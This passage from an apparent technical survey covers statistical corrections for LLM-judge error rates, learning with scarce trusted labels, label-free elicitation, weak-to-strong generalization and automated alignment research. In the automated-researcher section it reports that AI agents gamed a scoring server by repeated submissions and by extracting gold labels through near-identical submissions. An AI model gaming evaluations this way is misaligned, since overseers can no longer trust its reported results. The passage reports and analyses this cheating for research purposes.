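The first term is the harm that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The developer measures f on all the replies and estimates Se and Sp from the gold set. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90, specificity is 0.95 and 5% of replies are harmful. The judge flags 4.5% of replies correctly and 4.75% wrongly, for a total of 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate. The formula corrects 9.25% to 5%.

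The correction assumes that the gold labels are right, that the judge does better than chance (Se + Sp > 1), and that its sensitivity and specificity are the same in use as on the gold set. Harmful replies don't have to be equally common in both, which is useful because developers often add harmful replies to a gold set on purpose, as StrongREJECT did.

The estimate is less certain than the size of the judge's output suggests. Its variance is approximately

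[f(1 − f)/N + (1 − h)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + h² Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where N is the number of replies that the judge scored, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies in the gold set. Collecting more verdicts from the judge shrinks only the first term. In the example, 100 gold labels of each kind give a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points around the estimate of 5%, even with unlimited verdicts. Almost all of that comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most replies are harmless. A random sample of 200 replies, with about 190 harmless ones, would bring the margin down to 3.6 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

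However, those 200 random labels would give a margin of only 3.0 points without a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for this correction to beat human labels alone. If both are 90%, the true rate must also lie between about 17% and 83%, and serious misconduct is usually much rarer than 17%.

### Prediction-powered inference

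Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms. It estimates the judge's average error on the gold set and subtracts it:

estimate = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ − (1/n) Σ (Jⱼ − Gⱼ)

Here J is 1 if the judge flags a reply and 0 if it doesn't, and G is 1 if the gold label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "harmless". The first sum covers the N replies that only the judge has scored, and the second covers the n replies with gold labels.

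Suppose the judge flags 925 of 10,000 replies, or 9.25%. People label another 400 and find 22 harmful, while the judge flags 38 of the same 400. The judge's rate is therefore too high by 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points, and subtracting this from 9.25% gives a corrected estimate of 5.25%.

The method assumes that the gold labels are right and that the labelled replies are a random sample of the same population as the rest. If so, the estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. A bad judge does make it less precise, sometimes less precise than the gold labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

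estimate = (1/n) Σ Gⱼ + λ[(1/N) Σ Jᵢ − (1/n) Σ Jⱼ]

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the gold labels. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the gold labels. For the judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, the best weight is about 0.48. With that weight, 200 random gold labels and unlimited verdicts give a margin of error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 for the original method and 3.0 for the gold labels alone.

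Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds generally. For yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. The tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible for this kind of data.

### When the gold set doesn't match real use

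That comparison assumes that the gold set and the replies in use come from the same population. Suppose a team measures its judge on short chat replies and then uses it on long records of AI agents at work. These records contain more harmless material that looks suspicious, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.85. The judge now flags 18.75% of records. The team still puts 0.95 into the formula and gets (0.1875 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or about 16%, when the true rate is 5%.

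In every case here, the true rate in use is 5%, and the gold set gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If the specificity in use stays at 0.95 but the sensitivity is only 0.50, the judge flags 7.25% and the formula estimates the true rate at about 2.6%. The table adds the results for prediction-powered inference.

| What differs in use | Judge flags | Sensitivity-specificity correction | Prediction-powered inference |
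|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.25% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Specificity is 0.85 | 18.75% | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| Sensitivity is 0.50 | 7.25% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Harm is rarer than in the gold set, where half the replies are harmful | 9.25% | 5.0% | 11.75% |

The last row uses the same judge, but half of the gold set is harmful, so missed cases outnumber false alarms. The judge's average error on this set is −2.5 points, so prediction-powered inference raises the estimate when it should lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only the sensitivity-specificity correction stayed unbiased when the share of true cases changed. They prefer that correction mainly for this reason, despite its higher variance.

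The other rows follow from a simple formula. If Se′ and Sp′ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity in use, the first correction is wrong by

[h(Se′ − Se) + (1 − h)(Sp − Sp′)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

When 5% of replies are harmful, one point of specificity therefore matters 19 times as much as one point of sensitivity. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method and conclude that getting the false-alarm rate right matters more when failures are rare.

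A drop in sensitivity moves the estimate less, but it makes a model look safer than it is. Sensitivity dropped, for example, when HarmBench's judge scored replies rewritten as stories.

The judge's verdicts can't reveal either problem. A flag rate of 18.75% could mean that the judge raises more false alarms or that the true rate of harm has risen to 16.2%. The margin of error doesn't cover this mistake, because it accounts only for chance in sampling. Someone has to label replies from current use to tell the two apart.

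### When the gold labels are wrong

Both corrections assume the gold labels are correct. In prediction-powered inference, wrong labels shift the estimate by the average error across all the gold labels. If 8 of the 22 replies that people marked as harmful were actually harmless, the average error would be 8 in 400, or 2 percentage points, and the estimate would be 5.25% instead of 3.25%.

A better judge doesn't make up for mistakes in the gold labels. Even if the judge were perfect, the formula would adjust its true rate to match the labellers' mistaken one. More labels from the same people don't help either if they keep making the same kind of mistake, because the extra labels only shrink the margin of error around the wrong value.

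Mistakes in opposite directions cancel only if there are equally many of each, which is unlikely when harm is rare. If labellers get 2% of harmless replies and 2% of harmful ones wrong, and 5% of replies are harmful, the false positives add 1.9 percentage points to the estimated rate of harm and the false negatives remove 0.1, so the estimate is 1.8 points too high.

Wrong labels can do more damage to the sensitivity-specificity correction when the gold set has an artificial share of harmful replies. Take a gold set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, and suppose the labellers mark 20 of the harmful ones as harmless. The judge correctly flags 18 of those 20, but each counts as a false alarm. The judge's specificity then appears to be 81% instead of 95%. If it flags 9.25% of replies in use, the formula gives a harmful rate of −14%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a smaller labelling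 error could give a believable figure that is much too low.

### At most twice the labels

Even with a perfect gold set, there is a limit to how many labels a judge can save. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with unlimited verdicts, n gold labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

gold labels without a judge. No unbiased method can beat this if the labelled items are a random sample and the method uses only the verdicts and the labels.

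For a model under evaluation, let b be its true score, meaning the share of its replies that are good. Let p be the share of good replies that the judge passes (its true-positive rate here, because "positive" now means good), and q the share of bad replies that it rejects (its true-negative rate). The judge passes a share m = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) of all replies, and

ρ² = [b / (1 − b)] × (p − m)² / [m(1 − m)]

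The judge's agreement with the truth is bp + (1 − b)q. By the main theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 when this agreement is between 0.5 and the model's score b, inclusive. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the gold labels, however many verdicts it provides.

Suppose a model has a score of 0.90, and a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.88 and a true-negative rate of 0.60. The judge is correct 85.2% of the time, so the theorem applies. It passes 83.2% of replies, which makes ρ² about 0.148. A hundred gold labels are then worth 100 / (1 − 0.148), or about 117.

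The limit exists because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are bad and the judge is right about 90, so it makes 10 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 10 bad replies along with 10 good ones, so only half of its rejections are right. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 gold labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 gold labels alone. At worst, the judge passes every reply, and its verdicts add no information.

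A judge saves fewer gold labels as harmful replies become rarer, which matters for safety because most replies from a deployed chatbot are harmless. With the judge of sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, 100 gold labels give an estimate as precise as about 169 would alone when 5% of replies are harmful, but only about 115 when 1% are.

### Exceptions to the limit

The limit doesn't apply if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, gold labels can be worth up to four times as much. Dorner and colleagues expect the judge to make fewer mistakes when the task is much easier to check than to do, when a strong model judges a weak one, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

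The first exception helps less with rare harm than it might seem to. If only 1% of replies are harmful, the judge has to disagree with the gold labels on fewer than 1% of replies to avoid the limit, even though recognising a dangerous reply may be much easier than training a chatbot never to give one. The disagreements among HarmBench's annotators suggest that people can't always be that accurate either.

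Judges that return a probability instead of a yes or no save somewhat more gold labels, but under a similar condition, prediction-powered inference still can't cut the number needed by more than half. Another option is to divide the replies into groups, such as those where the judge is confident and those where it isn't, and sample from each. For strong models, this also rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half compared with sampling from the same groups without a judge.

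The team also calculated how much model judges could reduce the number of gold labels needed on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judges more than doubled the effective number of gold labels only when leading models of the time evaluated the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the gain was often well below a factor of two.

### How many labels judges have saved in practice

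Newer tests have mostly found smaller gains than the theorem allows. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. They treated a tenth of the votes as gold labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest.

Tuned prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals for the win rate that were 27 to 30 points wide. The original version gave intervals of 35 to 44 points, and the sensitivity-specificity correction gave intervals of 76 to 96 points, which are almost useless. The standard formula gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so even the best method showed no visible gain from using these judges. The judges were weak on this task, with sensitivity and specificity summing to 1.14 to 1.46, where 1 is chance.

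Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes. None was accurate enough for the researchers' correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's task was easier, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 versions of language-model judges on a larger set of human ratings. Workers had rated AI replies to tasks from occupations they had experience in, using a nine-point scale where 7 or more meant acceptable without edits. Of the 45,796 ratings, 4,501 were for testing. The workers accepted 61.1% of the test replies. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, although most judges were fairly good at telling which of two replies a worker preferred.

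Calibration on gold labels, here workers' ratings, brought the judges' overall acceptance rates within 0.1 points of the workers', but a constant taken from the labelled ratings, with no judge, came as close. The judges' calibrated scores added very little information about individual replies, explaining at most 8.5% of the variation in ratings. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, 100 gold labels combined with the judges' scores are therefore worth at most 109 gold labels alone.

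A judge could therefore reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by at most about 4.3%. In the main tests of prediction-powered inference, the typical reduction was zero, and the intervals were wider than those from human labels alone. The judges' errors may not explain all of this, because only one worker rated each reply. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average worker's opinion would have missed much of the variation in the ratings.

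The study also shows that a judge should be chosen by how accurately it estimates the figure it will be used to report. When Lyu and Thompson picked the judge that was best at ordering replies, its acceptance rate was wrong by 10.5 points on average. The error was 5.8 points when they instead picked the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate on one half of the tasks and tested it on the other half.

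### Using more of what the gold set shows

Some newer methods try to get more information from the same gold labels. Shen and colleagues estimate the rate of harm, the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together, choosing the values that best fit both the gold labels and the judge's verdicts. They also restrict the judge's two rates to ranges that are plausible given the gold labels. These ranges are wide when there are few gold labels and narrower when there are more.

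The ranges reduce random error in the estimate but can bias it slightly. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies with safety labels, the method reduced mean squared error (which counts both bias and random error) by about 9% compared with the best earlier methods. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately at different confidence levels reduced it by about 30% when labels were scarce. If random error dominates, that is roughly equivalent to having 43% more labels. The gain depends on the ranges being right. In the simpler case where a developer assumes fixed error rates, wrong rates cause a bias that remains no matter how much data is collected.

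Another approach corrects a judge's scores separately for different groups of answers. If a judge scores long answers 4 points too high and equally common short ones 4 points too low, its average error is zero, so correcting its average would change nothing. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a judge's confidence until it is right on average within many overlapping groups, such as answers from the judge's own model family. The method can also correct bias in groups that nobody has named, if the features it uses reveal the pattern in the judge's errors. On five benchmarks, it reduced these biases and made the judge more accurate. But if the features don't capture the pattern, a group's bias can remain after calibration, and it can be larger in smaller groups.

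### Learning from mostly untrusted data

Correcting an average is enough for reporting how often a model misbehaves, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Training uses the individual labels, and an older line of research is about how much a few trusted examples can help when most of the data may be bad.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider a dataset in which only a fraction α of the points are genuine, meaning drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary. If half the data are genuine, the other half could be a shifted copy, and nobody could tell from the data alone which half is real. An algorithm can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, which is called list-decodable learning.

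In semi-verified learning, the algorithm has untrusted data and k verified points that certainly come from the right distribution. It uses the untrusted data to narrow the possibilities to a short list of m candidate answers, then uses the verified points to choose among them. The number of verified points needed for this choice grows only with the logarithm of m.

For estimating a mean, the list has roughly 1/α candidates, and one of them is within about

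σ√(log(2/α) / α)

of the true mean, up to a constant factor, where σ bounds the spread of the genuine data in any direction. If 10% of the data are genuine, there are on the order of ten candidates. The error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, whereas ten verified points used alone in 1,000 dimensions would typically miss the mean by about 10σ.

The algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate, then forces all the estimates to stay within a small region. Bad points can affect the result only by distorting this region. The algorithm detects and removes them if they distort it a lot, and smaller distortions do little harm.

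These guarantees don't apply directly to a judge's verdicts. The theory assumes that the genuine points are a random sample, but a judge's correct verdicts are probably concentrated on easy replies. The general theorem works well for estimating means, but Charikar and colleagues show that it guarantees almost nothing for a simple linear classifier, which is closer to sorting replies into harmful and harmless.

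The verified points also can't improve on the best answer in the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so semi-verified learning had large errors too. The paper studies whether more accurate lists are possible. When it appeared, the best achievable accuracy for semi-verified learning was still an open question.

### Gold loss correction

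Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, developed a more practical method for training classifiers on unreliable labels. It uses a table C in which the entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability that an item of true class i carries the label j. With two classes, the table contains just the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements. The method has three steps:

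1. Train a classifier on the unreliable labels, so that it learns to predict them, mistakes included.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each true class i and average its predicted probabilities. These averages form row i of the table.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the true class. On untrusted examples, multiply its predictions by the table before comparing them with the unreliable labels. On trusted examples, compare them directly.

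The third step doesn't penalise the classifier when its answers differ from the unreliable labels in the way the table predicts. If those labels call 60% of cats dogs, the classifier can answer "cat" for all the cats and still account for the "dog" labels.

The correction works very well when the mistakes follow a simple pattern. In one test on small photographs in ten classes, the researchers switched a share of each class's labels to one particular wrong class, varying the share from none to all. With 2,500 trusted labels among 50,000, the average error was 6.6%, compared with 53.3% without the correction and 39.6% with the trusted labels alone. A few trusted examples of each class are enough to show which wrong class its labels were switched to.

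A second test is closer to using a language model as a judge. The unreliable labels came from a weak classifier that was right only 40% of the time. With 500 trusted labels, the correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9%, and with 5,000 it reduced it from 25.9% to 19.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues take the small gain from 500 labels as a sign that the weak classifier's mistakes had little overall bias.

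A single table also applies the same error rates to every item in a class. If a judge misses harm mainly in stories, using one sensitivity for all harmful replies would make the correction too weak for stories and too strong for everything else.

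## Training without gold labels: internal coherence and weak supervision

The corrections in the previous section all need some trusted labels, but people may be unable to supply them for a task that is too hard to judge reliably. Several methods therefore train a model without gold labels for the task, using the model's own judgments or those of a weaker model.

"Without gold labels" usually refers only to training. Researchers may still need thousands of labels to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and to test whether the method worked.

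### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The model may already have concepts such as a correct maths solution, and ICM tries to draw them out. The model labels a set of claims as true or false, then is trained on those labels.

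ICM looks for a set of labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled items) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The model reads the other claims and their labels as worked examples, and P is the probability it then assigns to yᵢ. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same maths problem are both labelled true. α sets the balance between the two terms.

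Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others. The claim may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and choose the pair with the highest score.
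4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Repeat, gradually lowering T so that the search accepts fewer changes for the worse.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- A: Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- C: Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

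A contradicts B, and C contradicts D. The table gives scores for four of the 16 possible sets of labels, calculated with made-up probabilities and the paper's starting value of 50 for α. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the others | α × sum of logs | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
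| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the top row fit the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The next row reverses them exactly and is just as consistent, so only the model's understanding of the word counts against it. Labeling everything true gets the best score, because identical labels are so easy to predict that the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset the advantage. This is why ICM also resolves contradictions directly. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules on one task, the search almost always gave every item the same label.

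### Results against gold and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on three tasks. The models had to judge whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to primary-school maths problems were correct (GSM8K), and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca).

| Task | Training items | Test items | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with human or gold labels |
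|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| GSM8K | 2,560 | 2,971 | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Alpaca | 2,048 | 933 | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd) |

Each crowd label for Alpaca came from one person, while each test label was the majority verdict of four. ICM's 2.5-point lead on Alpaca is less certain than it looks, because the paper reports the variation between three training runs but not the sampling error from testing on only 933 pairs. Even if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, which is larger than the lead.

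ICM had a much clearer advantage over people at guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five hired annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model with ICM labels was right about 80% of the time. The researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

The team also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies, trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. The scores came from a production-quality reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which was presumably trained partly on human preferences, so human labels probably still helped confirm the result. On RewardBench,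 the ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels.

ICM can't draw out a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task description revealed this preference.

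### A leak in the consistency rules

Wen and colleagues at first suspected that gold labels had leaked into training, because their results seemed too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on different datasets, ran it on a copy of the data without labels, and had a co-author reproduce the findings with separate code and another model.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out a different leak. For TruthfulQA, the consistency rules came from the gold labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label. If the model is sure that London is wrong,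 the rule marks the other three wrong too. Deleting the labels from the data file wouldn't remove this information if the file still showed which answers shared a label. The leak probably explains only part of the result, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues dropped the consistency rules.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a model given no worked examples and one given many gold-labelled examples. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, perhaps because they show the model the subject of the task and the format of the answer. Another method, which used the model's own answers as examples for the next round and made them consistent, closed 83% to 100%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that ICM's more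 elaborate search helps.

When the team ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. Stopping at the peak would have given good labels, but finding the peak requires gold labels. By contrast, Wen and colleagues had adjusted α according to the speed of the search, which required no validation labels.

The size of the training set matters too. With about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, training on gold labels improved accuracy by around 10 points, while the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near-chance accuracy. Large gold sets probably teach a model something new in addition to drawing out what it already knows. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

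### Deliberately misleading datasets

Benchmarks such as GSM8K suit label-free methods because they have about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has an answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack these properties. They tested the method that reuses a model's answers as examples, but not ICM. They also tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One kind, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern of activity that confidently classifies a claim and its negation as opposite in truth.

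The researchers tested whether other features would distract the methods by having them pick the correct one of two maths solutions. They then added a line to each prompt in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. For most methods, changing the punctuation of one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. The professor's opinion probably had a larger effect because it is more noticeable to the model. When asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than truth.

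Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on labelled statements comparing the sizes of numbers exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalanced training data did not always reduce performance. To the researchers' surprise, some probes did as well or better on maths when all their training solutions were wrong.

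The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the spread in scores that came from the maths, where 50% would mean that the method treats both alike. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. Combining many probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

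Gold labels also influenced the probes' settings. The researchers read activity from the model layer that worked best on ordinary GSM8K, and used labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". Choosing the scale's direction takes very little information, but the wrong choice turns an AUROC of 0.87 into 0.13.

### Learning from a weaker model

Weak-to-strong generalization means that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the model that supplied them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying it in 2023 as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiment has three steps:

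1. Train a small model, the teacher, on gold labels.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (gold-trained model − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as a model trained on gold labels. In one experiment in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the teacher scored 64.7% on science questions, the student 77.9% and the gold-trained model 93.4%. The student recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the teacher and the gold-trained model, a PGR of 0.46. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the student's PGR was only 0.04.

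Burns's team found that students can do better if training also reinforces their own confident answers. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. With equal weights, training rounds the student's answer up to 100% and averages it with the teacher's 30%, giving a target of 65%. In the same experiments by Lang and colleagues, this method raised the PGR on science questions to 0.61 but lowered it to −0.11 on the reading questions, where the student ended up worse than its teacher.

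Lang and colleagues instead train the student to predict how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The student learns from its own label when this probability is above 80%, and otherwise from the teacher's label, adjusted towards those of similar questions. The PGR rose to 0.65 on science questions and 0.15 on the reading questions. But this filter needs gold labels, because the researchers trained it by comparing the student's answers to questions from another dataset with the known correct ones. The filter worked about as well with any of three such datasets, which is encouraging. However, all three contain questions that people can answer, so the test doesn't show whether a student can predict its own accuracy on questions that people can't.

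### Unfamiliar data and borrowed rewards

A weak teacher can do more harm when it labels data unlike the data it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than the teacher.

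Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree, then learns the task and how much weight to give each teacher at the same time. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which that was. On image classification, RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55%. Jeon and colleagues set aside 10% of the unfamiliar images to choose settings such as the learning rate. Choosing settings with the teachers' labels would favour those that reproduce the teachers' mistakes, so a few gold labels would be useful for this step.

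Gold labels can also enter through the teacher's own training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then rewarded a larger model for replies that this training had made more likely in the small one. The larger model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, although the small model scored only 51.3%. This second stage required no correct answers, but the small model's rewards had depended on them.

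### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents invent better weak-to-strong methods. Two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had no access to the gold labels. They sent predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the labels and returned a PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set. Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one.

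An agent could also extract labels by submitting its predictions twice with only one answer changed. The version with the higher score contained the correct answer. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

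The labels may also contain errors. Part of the chat test came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, where the audit described earlier flagged many suspect items. An agent that maximises agreement with these labels can score higher by reproducing their mistakes.

Results on other data are better evidence that the methods work. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, after some retuning. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

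In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner separated the uses of labels more carefully. They had agents reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. For each failure, the agents optimised scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one with Anthropic's auditing tool Petri. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. But the chosen methods also did better than the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits, which were not used to select them.

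In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% isn't an independent test, because the agents were optimising the Petri scores directly. Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, which leaves automated researchers with nothing to optimise.

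### Which labels remain

| Method | Labels for training | Labels for choosing settings | Labels for confirming the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | None, apart from the leak on TruthfulQA | None reported, but choosing when to stop could require some | About 900 to 3,000 test labels per task |
| Contrast-consistent search, as Canavan and colleagues used it | None | Gold labels for the layer and the direction | Gold test labels |
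| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | Gold labels for the teacher | Depends on the experiment | Gold test labels, and more to train the comparison model |
| Lang and colleagues' selective training | Gold labels for the teacher and the filter | The same settings for every dataset | As for ordinary weak-to-strong training |
| RAVEN | Gold labels from familiar data for the teachers | A separate part of the unfamiliar data | Gold labels for the unfamiliar data |
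| Automated researchers, April 2026 | Gold labels for the teacher | Repeated scores from the gold test set | Maths and coding labels |
| Automated researchers, August 2026 | No benchmark labels | Public benchmarks and one hidden benchmark | Petri audits, scored by a model |

Confirming a result takes fewer labels than training a model. The margin of error on ICM's 90.9% is about 1.8 points with 1,000 test labels and about 4 with 200. But the labels have to come from the task itself, and these methods are meant for tasks that people can't label reliably. Researchers can measure success today because they test them on tasks with known answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method had learned the wrong concept, there would be no gold labels to reveal the error, which could go unnoticed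 until it caused serious harm.

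## Checking without gold labels: program checks, disagreement and peer prediction

Researchers who train a model without gold labels still need to confirm that the result is right. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. For others, researchers can compare the verdicts of several judges, or reward each judge for reports that help predict the other judges' reports. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the labels and is only as reliable as that assumption.

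### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, but Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The method has three steps:

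1. Turn an existing fuzz test into a formal statement that, for every such input, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
2. Have Claude write a proof of the statement, fixing any bugs it finds on the way.
3. Run the proof through the kernel of Rocq, the core program of a proof-checking system, which rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

Claude's proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them or trust Claude, because an invalid proof can pass only if the proof checker has a bug. Developers therefore don't need gold labels to estimate how often the proofs are wrong.

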